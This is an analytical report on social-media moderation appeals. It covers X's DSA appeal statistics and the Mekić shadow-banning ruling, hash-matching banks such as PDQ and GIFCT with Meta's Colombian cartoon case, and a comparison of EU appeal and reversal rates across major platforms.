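X published EU totals for 21 October 2023 to 31 March 2024. For the next six months, it gave figures only by country, so the totals below for that period are sums of the country figures.

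| Appeals against | Oct 2023 to Mar 2024 | Reversed | Apr to Sep 2024 | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspensions | 285,785 | 12.2% | 236,825 | 24.9% |
| Actions on content | 39,858 | 9.3% | 30,884 | 8.9% |
| Limited reach | 11,650 | 54.8% | 16,521 | 46.3% |
| Sensitive media actions | 5,212 | 53.0% | 2,475 | 71.6% |
| Limits on live features | 1,147 | 0% | 1,797 | 0.1% |
| All | 343,652 | 13.9% | 288,502 | 24.7% |

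The success rate for suspension appeals doubled in half a year. X may have suspended more people by mistake, found a fault that had affected many accounts, become more lenient, or changed how it calculates the rate.

Other figures in the October 2024 report suggest that counting is at least part of the answer. X's reversal rates for automated suspensions, broken down by language, are at most 16.4% for spam and usually below 1% for child exploitation. These two categories accounted for about 99% of all suspensions in the previous report. Unless that mix changed enormously, the overall rate of 24.9% probably doesn't come from the same appeals.

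X calculates appeal rates as a share of suspensions, yet many exceed 100%. For intellectual property, the rate in one language reaches 1,304.6%, or about 13 appeals per suspension. Users may have appealed repeatedly or appealed suspensions from earlier periods. Repeat appeals would also distort the reversal rate. If a wrongly suspended user lost three appeals and won the fourth, the reversal rate would be 25%, even though X had corrected its mistake.

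The April 2024 report separates automated decisions from those made by people. Users appealed 1.5% of the automated decisions, and X reversed 17.1% of those appealed. They appealed 7.2% of the manual decisions, and X reversed 9.3% of those. Nearly 99% of automated suspensions were for spam, and few spammers appeal. The few users who did appeal automated decisions were probably innocent more often than those who didn't, which could explain the higher reversal rate. It could also be higher because software makes more mistakes than people.

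### How long X's appeals take

X took about 20 minutes to decide the typical appeal against enforcement of its own rules in the period to March 2024. In the next six months, the median time for suspension appeals was under an hour in every EU country except Lithuania. In Germany, where users filed more than 55,000 such appeals, the median was about six minutes.

Appeals over content took longer, and the differences between countries were huge:

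| Country | Suspension appeals, median hours | Content appeals, median hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Spain | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| France | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| Poland | 0.4 | 10.3 |
| Germany | 0.1 | 186.9 |
| Netherlands | 0.2 | 344.5 |
| Italy | 0.3 | 349.3 |

X had no Dutch-speaking moderators, but that may not explain the two-week wait for appeal decisions in the Netherlands. German users waited more than a week and Spanish users about an hour, although X listed 69 German speakers and 15 Spanish speakers. Polish users also got fairly quick decisions, with one moderator who spoke Polish as a secondary language. In six countries, including Italy and the Netherlands, the median wait was between 341 and 358 hours, or about two weeks. Six national queues would be unlikely to produce such similar delays by chance, so a common cause is more plausible, such as X clearing a backlog on one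 date or closing old cases after two weeks.

It is also odd that appeals against suspensions were decided faster, since they usually take longer to review. Many suspended spam accounts are probably easy to recognize, and repeat appeals may be refused quickly. In other cases, six minutes from filing to decision leaves little time for a person to read the case.

### What the staff cuts can explain

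The number of appeals per moderator hardly changed between the two reporting periods in 2023 and 2024, so these figures show no sign that the cuts overloaded the people who decide appeals. Appeals fell by 25%, from about 2,100 a day to 1,600, while the number of moderators fell by 26%. The appeals figures cover only the EU and the moderator figures are global, so this comparison would miss a surge in appeals elsewhere.

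In the second half of 2025, by contrast, X received more than twice as many appeals a month as in mid-2024, had 17% fewer moderators, and left most of the appeals without a recorded decision. A staff shortage is a more plausible explanation for this period, although X still appeared to have enough moderators for the load. Part of the increase in appeals could come from counting more kinds of complaint, because the EU introduced a new reporting template in July 2025.

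The staff cuts most clearly affected language coverage. X had one Dutch speaker in 2023 and then none, so anyone who decides an appeal over a Dutch post now has to rely on translation or on colleagues whose knowledge of Dutch X does not report. The cuts probably also contributed to the slower response to hateful tweets. The doubled reversal rate can't be attributed to them because it is unclear what the rate measures. Restoring banned accounts was a policy choice that X could have made with any number of staff.

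### Limiting reach instead of removing posts

X calls its approach "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach". It says it designs its moderation to reduce risks without unnecessarily restricting use of the service or fundamental rights, "especially freedom of expression", and describes its appeals system as "robust". X also says it tests each automated system before launch on samples reviewed by people. Appeals can lead to further checks after launch, because engineers look at a system again if its rate of complaints or reversals changes sharply.

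The preference for limiting reach is obvious in the figures for hateful conduct but not for violent speech:

| October 2023 to March 2024 | Hateful conduct | Violent speech |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with limited reach | 475,708 | 5,359 |
| Content removed | 3,598 | 194,657 |
| Accounts suspended | 714 | 11,543 |

A mistake harms the user less under this approach. If X's software wrongly flagged the history teacher's clip of an extremist rally as hateful conduct, the clip would probably stay online and the teacher would keep the account.

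X seems to limit the reach of posts by mistake often. About half of the appeals against these limits succeeded in both periods, a far higher share than for appeals over suspensions or content. Software imposed 87% of the limits in the first period, all of them for hateful conduct. Human moderators were not necessarily more accurate. In the second period, X reversed at least half of their appealed decisions to limit posts for abuse and harassment in every language with a reported figure, and more than 70% in nearly all of them. Some of these percentages may be based on only a few appeals.

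Users appealed only about 2% of the limits on reach in the first period. Many may have agreed with X or thought the limit too minor to appeal. Others may not have known about the limit, since a post with limited reach looks normal to its author. One user in the Netherlands who learned of a limit from other people took X to court.

### Danny Mekić and the missing explanation

Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, had used Twitter since 2008 and paid for a Premium account. In October 2023, he posted about criticism of an EU proposal to combat child sexual abuse. He thought the proposal would lead to hundreds of millions of people's chats being scanned, and had also written a newspaper article on the subject. On 13 October, another user reported that Mekić's account could no longer be found.

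According to the judgment of the Court of Amsterdam (2024), X had stopped suggesting his account when people tried to mention it, left his posts out of search results and hidden them from the timelines of users who didn't follow him. This is known as shadow banning, because the user can keep posting as if nothing had changed.

Mekić tried unsuccessfully to contest the shadow ban through X's forms and by email. One form displayed a message that there was no restriction. Another, which he found through a search engine, had little room for text and no way to attach a file, and it returned an error when he tried to use it. He emailed X on 13 October and again two days later. X replied that a specialist would review his request soon and "may get back to you in select cases".

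X said it sent a fuller answer on 14 November, but Mekić disputed receiving it and X could not prove that it had arrived. In that email, X explained that its automated systems look for posts associated with child sexual exploitation and may restrict them, with safeguards for journalists and researchers. Those safeguards evidently did not protect Mekić, a researcher who had just written for a national newspaper.

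X's lawyers did not tell Mekić which post had caused the restriction until 12 January 2024, three months after it was imposed. X had reviewed the post again, found no violation and lifted the restriction, which according to the court happened in October 2023. X therefore corrected its mistake fairly quickly but did not explain it until Mekić had gone to court.

Mekić used the European small claims procedure without a lawyer. X objected that the case was too complex for the procedure and that setting up a proper contact point would cost far more than its €5,000 limit. The court rejected both arguments. If a company's costs in other cases counted, hardly anyone could bring a small claim against a large platform.

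The court then dealt with his main claims as follows:

| Mekić's claim | Result |
|---|---|
| X breached its contract | Upheld, with $1.87 in damages |
| X acted unlawfully by giving no proper reasons | The court found a breach of Article 17 of the DSA but made no formal declaration |
| X must now supply those reasons | Dismissed, because he had since learned them |
| X must provide a working contact point | Upheld for Mekić, within two weeks |
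| X must lift any remaining restriction | Dismissed, because none remained |

In response to the contract claim, X relied on terms that let it withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason. The court held these terms unfair to consumers. It accepted that preventing the spread of child abuse material is important enough to justify intervention, but Mekić's post contained none, and the court did not excuse X because an automated system had wrongly flagged it.

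X's messages also fell short of Article 17 because none of them mentioned an appeal, out-of-court settlement or the courts. X, which had been cutting its moderation team, cited the enormous number of posts on its platform in its defense. The court replied that the DSA expects more of large platforms, and that X had not explained what staff or money it had devoted to communicating with users.

The court did not decide whether X's appeal process was adequate. Mekić relied on the duties to give reasons and to provide a contact point, and his case shows why users need these before they can appeal. Without a notice, he had no decision to appeal, and according to the form, no decision existed.

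In *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024) called it the first ruling on shadow banning under Article 17, to his knowledge, and the first award of damages under the DSA. The court awarded the $1.87 for breach of contract, however, so the second claim needs qualification. The sum refunded about six days of the plaintiff's subscription, and a user with a free account would have had no fee to recover.

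The penalty for not providing a contact point was also mild. At €100 a day, X would have taken 1,000 days to reach the maximum of €100,000.

A separate data protection case led to a stronger order. *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) discusses the two rulings together. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the court ordered X to explain the automated decision behind the shadow ban, including the factors it had considered, any "reputation scores" and labels attached to Mekić, and an internal system called Guano that records moderation actions on an account. X had a month to comply and faced a penalty of €4,000 for each day after that. Mekić served the order on 14 August 2024, and X handed over some of the information later that month.

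That order relied partly on Article 22 of the GDPR. If a few days of reduced visibility can count as a significant effect, the permanent suspension of an account should too. A user who wins an order like this would learn what the software had recorded, which is what someone appealing a suspension for spam or for a link to another account needs to know. But Mekić got the order by going to court, after X had already lifted the restriction.

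X contested its defeat, and the two sides were due back in court in March 2025, according to Leiden University's *Danny Mekić and X back in court* (2025), in which Mekić said that "Twitter doesn't want to be transparent".

### Automation in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence that people decide X's appeals is still BDO's finding that qualified staff made each decision. According to X (2025), BDO's audit covered 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. It therefore doesn't cover the next half-year, when X reported twice as many appeals as in 2024 and recorded no decision for most of them.

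The finding would also hold if Grok, X's built-in AI chatbot, recommended each outcome and a moderator clicked to confirm it. X's median times, as short as six minutes in 2024, do not rule this out.

It is hard to tell from X's own labels which decisions are automated. In the second half of 2025, X marked nearly all the decisions it sent to the EU's public database as not automated, although Trujillo and colleagues found that it had made them almost instantly. These were first decisions, not appeals, but X may be using "manual" loosely, so its description of appeals deserves the same caution.

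## Why removed content can stay blocked after a successful appeal

A successful appeal normally restores one post. If the platform's software removed that post because it matched a stored fingerprint of banned media, the fingerprint may remain in the system, and the software will then remove the next copy anyone uploads. Careful human review of appeals does not prevent this, because the reviewer rules only on the post.

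### How hash matching works

A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file. A platform keeps the hashes of banned images and videos in a hash-matching bank. When a user uploads an image, software computes its hash, compares it with those in the bank, and acts if it finds a match. Meta can program a bank to delete matching posts, cover them with a warning screen or leave them alone, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). Some of Meta's banks check only new uploads, while others also scan existing posts.

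An exact hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only identical files. Anyone can get around it by resaving the image at a lower quality. A perceptual hash changes only slightly when the image does, so it also finds resized and recompressed copies.

PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook developed, works in four steps:

1. Software reduces the image to 256 numbers, in a 16-by-16 grid, that describe its broad patterns of light and dark.
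2. It replaces each number with a 1 if it is above the median of the 256, and with a 0 if not. These 256 bits are the hash.
3. To compare two images, it counts the bits that differ. This count is the distance between them.
4. If the distance is no greater than a chosen threshold, it treats the images as a match.

The PDQ specification recommends a threshold of 31, according to software documentation on pkg.go.dev. Two images therefore match if at least 225 of the 256 bits in their hashes agree. Unrelated images would typically differ in about 128 bits, so they should rarely match by chance. But hashes are unreliable for images with very little detail, such as a photograph of a blank wall. The specification recommends discarding hashes with a quality score of 49 or less.

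Images that look alike but mean different things are a harder problem. The table shows both kinds of hash applied to Meta's example of the misleading health headline. The distances are hypothetical.

| Upload, compared with the banned image | Exact hash | PDQ distance | Result at a threshold of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same file | Match | 0 | Removed |
| The same image at lower quality | No match | 6 | Removed |
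| Screenshot with a menu bar | No match | 24 | Removed |
| Version with a corrected headline | No match | 4 | Removed |
| Unrelated photograph | No match | 126 | Stays up |

A lower threshold would not solve this, because the corrected version is closer to the banned image than the screenshot is. A threshold of 3 would leave the correction up but miss both altered copies that should be removed.

### One wrong entry and 10,000 uploads

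Suppose a reviewer adds a harmless cartoon to a bank by mistake. Users upload 100 copies a day for the next 100 days, and the software removes all 10,000. Of these users, 2% appeal successfully, and the platform restores their posts the same day. The table shows what happens if the platform does nothing else, and if ten successful appeals also trigger a review that takes the cartoon out of the bank.

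| What the platform does | Wrongful removals | Posts restored | Posts still down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restores only the appealed posts | 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 |
| Also corrects the bank, after a 30-day review | 3,500 | 70 | 3,430 |
| Also corrects the bank, after a two-day review | 700 | 14 | 686 |
| Corrects the bank in two days and restores every copy | 700 | 700 | 0 |

In the first case, every appeal with merit succeeds, but 98% of the innocent posts stay down. If each removal brought a strike, 9,800 strikes would also remain. The 200 restored posts could be removed again if the platform scans existing posts against the bank and doesn't exempt them.

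The history teacher's problem is different because the bank entry for the rally footage is correct. Deleting the entry would let the propaganda back onto the platform, but if it stays, the teacher's next lesson with the same footage could be removed too. The platform could keep the entry and send matches to a reviewer instead of deleting them. It could also put the approved lesson in what Meta calls an "ignore" bank, so the software leaves copies alone. That would protect a colleague who re-uploads the lesson, but probably not a new lesson that uses the footage differently.

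### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests in Colombia over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon in a comment. It imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Its text read "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick".

Meta removed the comment 16 months later, in January 2022, because the cartoon matched a picture in an image bank for criminal organisations. Only three people had viewed the comment, and nobody had reported it.

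A reviewer had put the cartoon in the bank by mistake. Meta told the Oversight Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank of this type, so either two people made the same mistake or the safeguard failed. The user appealed, but Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, on violence and incitement. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

Meta granted 210 of the 215 appeals (98%) that other users made over the cartoon, but left the cartoon in the bank. Its system for spotting banked images with many successful appeals alerted an engineering team around the time Meta removed the user's comment. A month later, when the Board raised the case, Meta had still not reviewed the entry. It is unclear whether the engineers had told anyone who could judge the cartoon.

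After the Board selected the case, Meta restored the comment and reversed all the other removals of the cartoon, along with the resulting strikes and feature limits. Appeals had therefore reached the right decision 210 times, and the alert had also been right, but neither had led anyone to correct the bank.

The number of people affected is not public. Meta verified how many posts it had removed after a lengthy process, but barred the Oversight Board from publishing the figure, saying it did not accurately reflect the quality of the system. The Board called the number significant and the outcome "extremely disproportionate". If 2% of affected users appealed, 215 appeals would mean about 10,750 removals, but the true appeal rate could easily have been higher or lower.

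### The Board's recommendations and Meta's response

The Board made three recommendations, none of them binding.

| Recommendation | Meta's response |
|---|---|
| Reassess banked content that attracts many successful appeals | Accepted in part, bank by bank |
| Limit the time between flagging a wrong entry and removing it | Separate standards for each bank |
| Publish error rates for the banks under each policy | Declined |

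Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that pauses enforcement against a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals, if these make up a reasonable share of all the appeals. Staff can then review the content and remove it from the bank used to find matches. Meta expected more of its teams to adopt this feature but did not promise it for every bank, because no single team runs them all.

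On the second, Meta wrote that for some established banks, its teams pick out, within 48 hours, content with a high appeal rate for possible review. This limit would not have helped the Colombian user, because Meta's alert in that case was prompt and the delay came afterwards.

In November, Meta (2023) marked the first recommendation as complete but described it as only partly implemented. By then it had set up a working group to advise teams on running their banks and to standardise their guidelines. Setting up the group did not meet either of the Board's two tests for completion. Meta had to tell the Board which appeal and success rates trigger a review, and confirm publicly that such reviews were active for all its banks of violating content. In March 2024, the Oversight Board's *H2 2023 Transparency Report* (2024) described Meta as "refining" the system.

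The issue returned in 2025 with symbols, such as runes, that hate groups use but that also have innocent meanings. In *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations*, the Oversight Board asked Meta to detect automatically when it was removing large numbers of innocent posts, using a system similar to the one Meta had built after the cartoon case.

In August 2025, Meta replied in *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) that its existing system already covered symbols. The system detects when a banked item starts to match more posts that break no rule, and staff then decide whether to remove the item from the bank. In the appendix to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026), Meta said it would keep using this system and was still considering extra guidance for the staff who add items to the banks.

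Meta therefore appears to have a repair process that it lacked, or at least failed to use, in early 2022. How well it works is harder to judge, because Meta's 2025 description gives no figures for how many entries staff have removed or how quickly.

Error rates for the banks might have filled that gap, but Meta argued that they would confuse readers because matching is only one part of its enforcement and a later step may correct an earlier error. This is a reasonable objection to counting every false match, since a match that a reviewer dismisses before removal harms nobody, but it is a weak objection to counting wrongful removals that reached users. In the 2026 appendix, Meta said it had launched the first version of a system for measuring the precision of its enforcement and would share performance data as the system matured.

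### Repairing the entry, the copies and the strikes

When a platform decides how many reversals should trigger a review of a bank entry, it needs to consider both the number of reversals and the share of appeals that succeed. Suppose a bank correctly contains a popular propaganda video, 2,000 users appeal, and reviewers mistakenly restore 40 copies. A rule that required only ten reversals would pause a correct entry. A rule that used only the success rate could also pause a correct entry, because if the only appeal succeeded by mistake, the rate would be 100%. Requiring at least ten reversals and a success rate of at least 50% would leave the propaganda video in the bank and catch the Colombian cartoon.

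Any such rule depends on how well appeals are decided. Meta's banks can also guide reviewers who are assessing banked content. A reviewer who sees that an image is in a bank for criminal organisations has a reason to uphold the removal. This is the automation bias found in the experiments described earlier. If software decides the appeal by checking the same bank again, it will uphold every removal, and the wrong entry will look accurate. A rule based on reversals also fails when few people appeal or when the platform does not allow appeals.

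Correcting the entry helps only future uploads. To restore the copies it has already removed, a platform needs a record of which entry caused each removal, and it must still have the posts. It also has to decide whether to restore them all at once, because a harmless cartoon could appear above a caption that threatens a named police officer, and that post should stay down. Similarly, under the Board's charter, Meta should consider applying a ruling to identical content "with parallel context". A platform could restore posts without captions immediately and send the rest to reviewers.

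EU law may not require any of this. The DSA requires platforms to reverse a decision in response to a justified complaint, so it seems to do little for the 98% of users in the example who never filed a successful one. A platform could answer every complaint correctly and still leave almost all of the wrongful removals in place.

Strikes also need correcting, because one bank entry can produce several strikes on the same account. If a user receives three strikes for posting the cartoon in three comments, then wins a single appeal, the platform may withdraw one strike and leave the other two, although all three came from the same mistake. To correct this fully, it would have to withdraw every strike linked to the entry, lift any current restrictions that depended on them, and check whether anyone had lost an account because of them. It should also tell the affected users, since those who think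 the strikes still count may be afraid to post.

Published error rates would help outsiders see whether these repairs work, but the rates should measure wrongful removals as well as wrong entries. Suppose a bank has 1,000 entries, 999 of them correct, and each correct entry matches ten uploads. If the one wrong entry matches 10,000 uploads, only 0.1% of the entries are wrong, but about half of the removals are. The Board asked for both the error rates for banked content and the volume of posts affected.

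### When companies share a database

CDT, a digital rights organisation that commented on the case, said the cartoon was probably in one of Meta's in-house banks (CDT, 2022). It could not tell whether Meta's banks also included hashes of terrorist and violent extremist material that companies share through the database of an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT).

That database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). A member company that finds such material on its platform can add a hash of it, and other members can compare their own uploads with that hash without receiving user data or a copy of the material. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube are among the members that use the database or are preparing to. X left GIFCT in 2025. TikTok joined the same year but is not on GIFCT's list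 of companies using the database.

According to GIFCT, when an upload on another company's platform matches a new hash, that company sends it to a human reviewer and then applies its own rules. This should stop many errors from spreading. However, each company decides how to use the database, and one that deleted matches automatically would immediately repeat the first company's mistake.

Human review is also less independent if the reviewer knows that another company has labelled the material as terrorist. About 92% of the hashes have a label for the type of behaviour involved, and about three-quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts. Whether footage glorifies an attack often depends on its context. Footage that one company found in a propaganda video may appear in a history lesson on another company's platform.

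Mistakes can also be harder to notice in a shared database. Suppose five small platforms each review a hash after ten successful appeals. If the same wrong hash leads each platform to remove 300 posts, and 2% of the affected users appeal successfully, each platform sees only six reversals and doesn't review the hash. Together they have 30 reversals, but they won't know this unless they share their appeal results.

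GIFCT has two main channels for corrections. The first is feedback, in which a member can agree or disagree with a hash's label and its inclusion, and GIFCT and the participating members can see the response. About 2% of hashes had any feedback at the end of 2024, according to GIFCT's *Annual & Transparency Report 2024* (2025), and about 2% did a year later. The vast majority of this feedback was agreement. The database may contain few mistakes, or members may rarely look for them. GIFCT had been trying to find out what discouraged members from taking part.

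The second channel is removal. Companies can withdraw hashes after reviewing their own submissions, after another member's feedback, or when the context changes. They may also withdraw a hash when they have deleted the original file at the end of their retention period. This is sensible because nobody can turn a hash back into a picture, so without the file, other members may be unable to check whether the hash belongs in the database until a matching upload appears.

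Withdrawing one hash may not unblock an image. The 2.4 million hashes represent about 408,000 distinct items, or roughly six per item, so other versions of the same image could still match. If a second company has already added the image to its own bank, correcting the shared database would not remove it from that bank.

Only GIFCT and its members can access the shared hash database, so a user has to appeal to the platform that removed the post. GIFCT requires its members to be able to handle appeals, but winning one does not necessarily change the shared hash. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* argues that people should be able to challenge wrongful removals and account suspensions, and that databases need feedback loops. In a simple version, a platform would automatically register disagreement with a shared hash whenever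 it reversed a removal that began with that hash.

### Why child abuse material needs more caution

A rule that pauses a bank entry after ten successful appeals is reasonable for a political cartoon but dangerous for child abuse material. If the entry is correct, every copy that gets through during the pause harms the child again. At the earlier example's rate of 100 uploads a day, a two-day pause would let 200 copies through. People who share such material have a strong motive to appeal, and they need only ten mistaken reversals to trigger the pause.

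The entries are also difficult to check because the law restricts who may keep or view these images. A platform cannot share them with more people for a second opinion, as it could with a cartoon.

An entry that protects a victim helps a platform find copies of an image that the victim could hardly track down alone. In one Instagram case involving an adult, a user reported an explicit AI-generated image of a female public figure from India, and Meta automatically closed both the report and the appeal. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), Meta removed the post and disabled the account only after the Oversight Board selected the case. Meta then added the image to a bank so that its software would find and remove other copies. If a platform wrongly deleted such an entry, somebody would have to find and report each new copy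 again.

These reasons justify a higher standard for removing entries, but wrong entries still need to come out. An innocent family photograph in one of these banks could lead to a mistaken ban for child exploitation, like those Meta has had to reverse. Meta does not allow appeals against some removals for child sexual exploitation, so there might be no successful appeals to trigger an alert.

While specialists check a disputed entry, a platform could keep blocking the image but suspend any strikes and permanent bans based only on that match. It could also require two specialists to agree before removing the entry, and have specialists check random samples of the bank so that errors could be corrected even if no one appealed.

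## Published appeal volumes and reversal rates

Meta uses the number of successful appeals to find wrong entries in its banks. Outsiders have to judge whole platforms on similar figures, many of which platforms publish only because EU law requires it.

The largest figure is the European Commission's total of 165 million appealed decisions, of which platforms reversed 30%, or almost 50 million. The total covers the period from when the Digital Services Act began to apply until about February 2026, but the Commission doesn't give exact dates or list the platforms it counted. The Act applied to the first very large platforms from August 2023 and to the rest six months later, so the total could cover 30 months or 24. It probably also includes online marketplaces, which must offer appeals too.

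Appeals have succeeded more often recently. In the second half of 2025, very large platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million appeals for which they reported an outcome, according to Maynard. If the Commission's total excludes that half-year, the reversal rate rose from 30% to 39%. If the total includes it, the earlier rate was only about 27%, assuming both counts cover the same services. TikTok decided a third of those 45.3 million appeals, but the rate without it is still 35.5%.

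### The reporting rules

Platforms used to file their DSA reports in incompatible formats with different categories. Since July 2025, they have had to collect data for a standard EU template. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, very large platforms report twice a year, by the end of August for January to June and by the end of February for July to December. Other platforms report once a year. The template breaks figures down by type of content, EU country and calendar month.

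The reports come as machine-readable files. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026) on Snapchat consists of 11 files. The seventh covers appeals and "recidivism", meaning suspensions of people who repeatedly post illegal content or file baseless complaints.

### Five platforms compared

The comparison below uses the first standard reports, which cover the second half of 2025. The platforms have since reported on the first half of 2026. TikTok's newer report lists about 104 million removals, according to Social Media Today, down from 112 million.

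| EU, second half of 2025 | Decisions | Appeals | Reversals | Appeal rate | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 6.6 million | 2.0 million | 3.9% | 30.1% |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 8.7 million | 3.5 million | 15.5% | 39.9% |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 15.4 million | 7.1 million | 6.0% | 46.2% |
| YouTube, including ads | 78.2 million | 7.0 million | 0.7 million | 9.0% | 9.6% |
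| X | 20.9 million | 0.6 million | — | 3.0% | — |

The decisions in the table include removals, bans and limits on reach that each platform imposed on its own initiative under its own terms. Trujillo and colleagues collected these figures. The appeals and reversal rates come from Maynard's tally, except for X's appeals, which come from the Danish study of transparency reports. The table has no reversal rate for X because the platform recorded no decision on about 71% of its appeals, and a rate based on the rest could be misleading.

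The appeal rates are approximate. EU users have at least six months to appeal, so many appeals in one report concern decisions counted in the previous one.

Maynard's tally does not include decision times. The latest median decision time for Facebook and Instagram is 54 minutes, which Meta reported for the first half of 2025.

### Bans and removals on Facebook

The totals in the table combine appeals over deleted comments with appeals over lost accounts. Readers can separate the two using Meta's last report in the old format. The rates below use figures from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

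| Facebook in the EU, first half of 2025 | Decisions | Appeals | Appeal rate | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts and other ordinary content removed | 23.8 million | 2,254,000 | 9% | 35% |
| Accounts banned for "account integrity" | 106.3 million | 2,841,000 | 3% | 20% |
| Accounts banned for fraud and deception | 320,000 | 118,000 | 37% | 36% |
| Accounts banned for other reasons | 2.1 million | 844,000 | 40% | 31% |

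Users appealed only 3.5% of all Facebook account bans, but account integrity bans, which presumably hit mostly fake accounts, lower that rate. Users appealed about 40% of bans made for other reasons. Facebook restored 862,000 accounts after appeals in six months, about 4,800 a day.

Reversal rates for removed content also vary widely with the rule involved:

| Reason for removal on Facebook | Removed by software | Appeal rate | Reversal rate |
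|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 3% | 94% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14% | 55% |
| Fraud and deception | 54% | 24% | 54% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 77% | 15% | 46% |
| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 71% | 17% | 41% |
| Spam | 99% | 4% | 27% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 18% | 16% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21% | 12% |

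If Facebook removed the history teacher's lesson for showing an extremist rally, the removal would probably fall under dangerous organisations, where 41% of appeals succeeded. If it treated the speaker's words as hateful conduct, the figure would be 12%. The teacher's own chance would depend on the lesson, but this difference between categories makes a platform's overall reversal rate a poor guide to any particular appeal.

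The 94% for cybersecurity looks like it came from a fault that affected many posts at once, such as a filter that treated a safe website as malicious, but the report doesn't explain it. A few such faults can raise a platform's overall rate without any change in how it handles ordinary appeals.

### Why the platforms differ

Some of the differences come from what each platform counts. TikTok reported 27.8 million removals in the EU for the first half of 2025 (TikTok, 2025) and about 112 million for the second. The figure rose fourfold because it included comments for the first time, as Global Dating Insights' *TikTok* reports, so TikTok did not necessarily become stricter. Adding millions of comment removals that few people contest would also lower the appeal rate, even if users appealed as many video removals as before.

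Facebook's low appeal rate is also fairly well documented. In the first half of 2025, Meta reported a very large number of account integrity bans on Facebook and few appeals against them. Accounts were still the subject of about 75% of Facebook's decisions in the second half. The share was higher on Instagram, at about 86%, yet Instagram's appeal rate was four times Facebook's. This may be because fewer of the accounts Instagram banned were fake, but Meta's totals don't show this.

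Instagram's appeals also fell, from 11.9 million against account bans alone in the first half of 2025 to 8.7 million of all kinds in the second half. The wave of bans for alleged child exploitation, which began around May 2025, could have raised the earlier number. The new template may also have changed what Meta counts.

Platforms may also differ in whether they count appeals from people who reported someone else's post. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received about 2.8 million of these appeals and about 6.7 million from the owners of content and accounts. The owners won about 27% of their appeals, and the people who had reported something won about 8%, so counting both groups would probably lower a platform's reversal rate. Facebook's figure of 6.6 million appeals for the second half may cover only owners, since it is so close to their total for the first half.

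YouTube's 9.6% reversal rate is harder to explain. It may be low partly because many of its appeals are repetitive or baseless. Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to stop processing complaints, for a reasonable period and after a warning, from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones. Very large platforms did this about 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025, and YouTube made 1.52 million of those suspensions, by Maynard's count.

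If each of YouTube's suspensions followed just two baseless appeals in the same period, those appeals would make up 43% of YouTube's total. Excluding them, YouTube's reversal rate would be about 17%, still below Facebook's 30%. No published figure shows how many appeals the suspended people filed.

It is also unclear which appeals YouTube treats as unfounded. YouTube allows only one appeal per termination, but a creator whose channel YouTube terminated by mistake may well appeal again after a rejection. If YouTube counts repeat attempts as abuse, it could refuse to process the creator's later appeals, including justified ones.

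More accurate software is not an obvious explanation for YouTube's low reversal rate. YouTube reported precision of about 86% for its automated moderation of user content, the lowest of the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues examined. TikTok reported 97.6%, yet it reversed nearly five times the share of appeals that YouTube did. However, the platforms may measure precision differently, and YouTube's reversal rate also covers appeals against decisions made by human moderators.

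Some online marketplaces have much higher reversal rates than TikTok. The fashion marketplace SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the appeals it decided, Google Shopping 90.3% and Amazon 67.1%. Maynard suggests that marketplaces take down many product listings and restore them after a second review. If some sellers add a missing document or correct a description before the listing is restored, a reversal may mean only that the seller has fixed the problem. Marketplace reversal rates are therefore not directly comparable with TikTok's.

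### Global figures

The platforms also publish worldwide figures, but they use their own definitions. Google's global report, as it appeared online in March 2025, listed 482,453 appeals against YouTube video removals in one quarter. YouTube reported about seven times as many appeals in the EU alone, an average of 3.5 million a quarter in the second half of 2025.

This gap comes mostly from different definitions. In June 2020, YouTube changed its global total to count only appeals against video removals, not other actions such as age restrictions, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. The EU figure includes appeals over ads and other decisions. Decision counts differ for the same reason. YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos worldwide in the second half of 2025, according to Google's *Transparency Center*, but reported about 30 million decisions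 on user content in the EU alone.

TikTok's global reports count reinstated videos. The table combines figures from Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* and IT-Online.

| TikTok worldwide | October to December 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 175.3 million | 184.0 million |
| Share removed by automated systems | 87% | 97% |
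| Videos reinstated | 8.4 million | 8.8 million |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 4.8% | 4.8% |

TikTok removed 22.7 million videos by means other than automation in the first of these quarters and 6.0 million in the second. The share of videos it reinstated hardly changed despite this large shift towards automation. The new automated removals may have been about as accurate as the decisions they replaced. Or they may have been less accurate, and the share stayed the same because fewer of the affected users appealed or because TikTok rejected more appeals.

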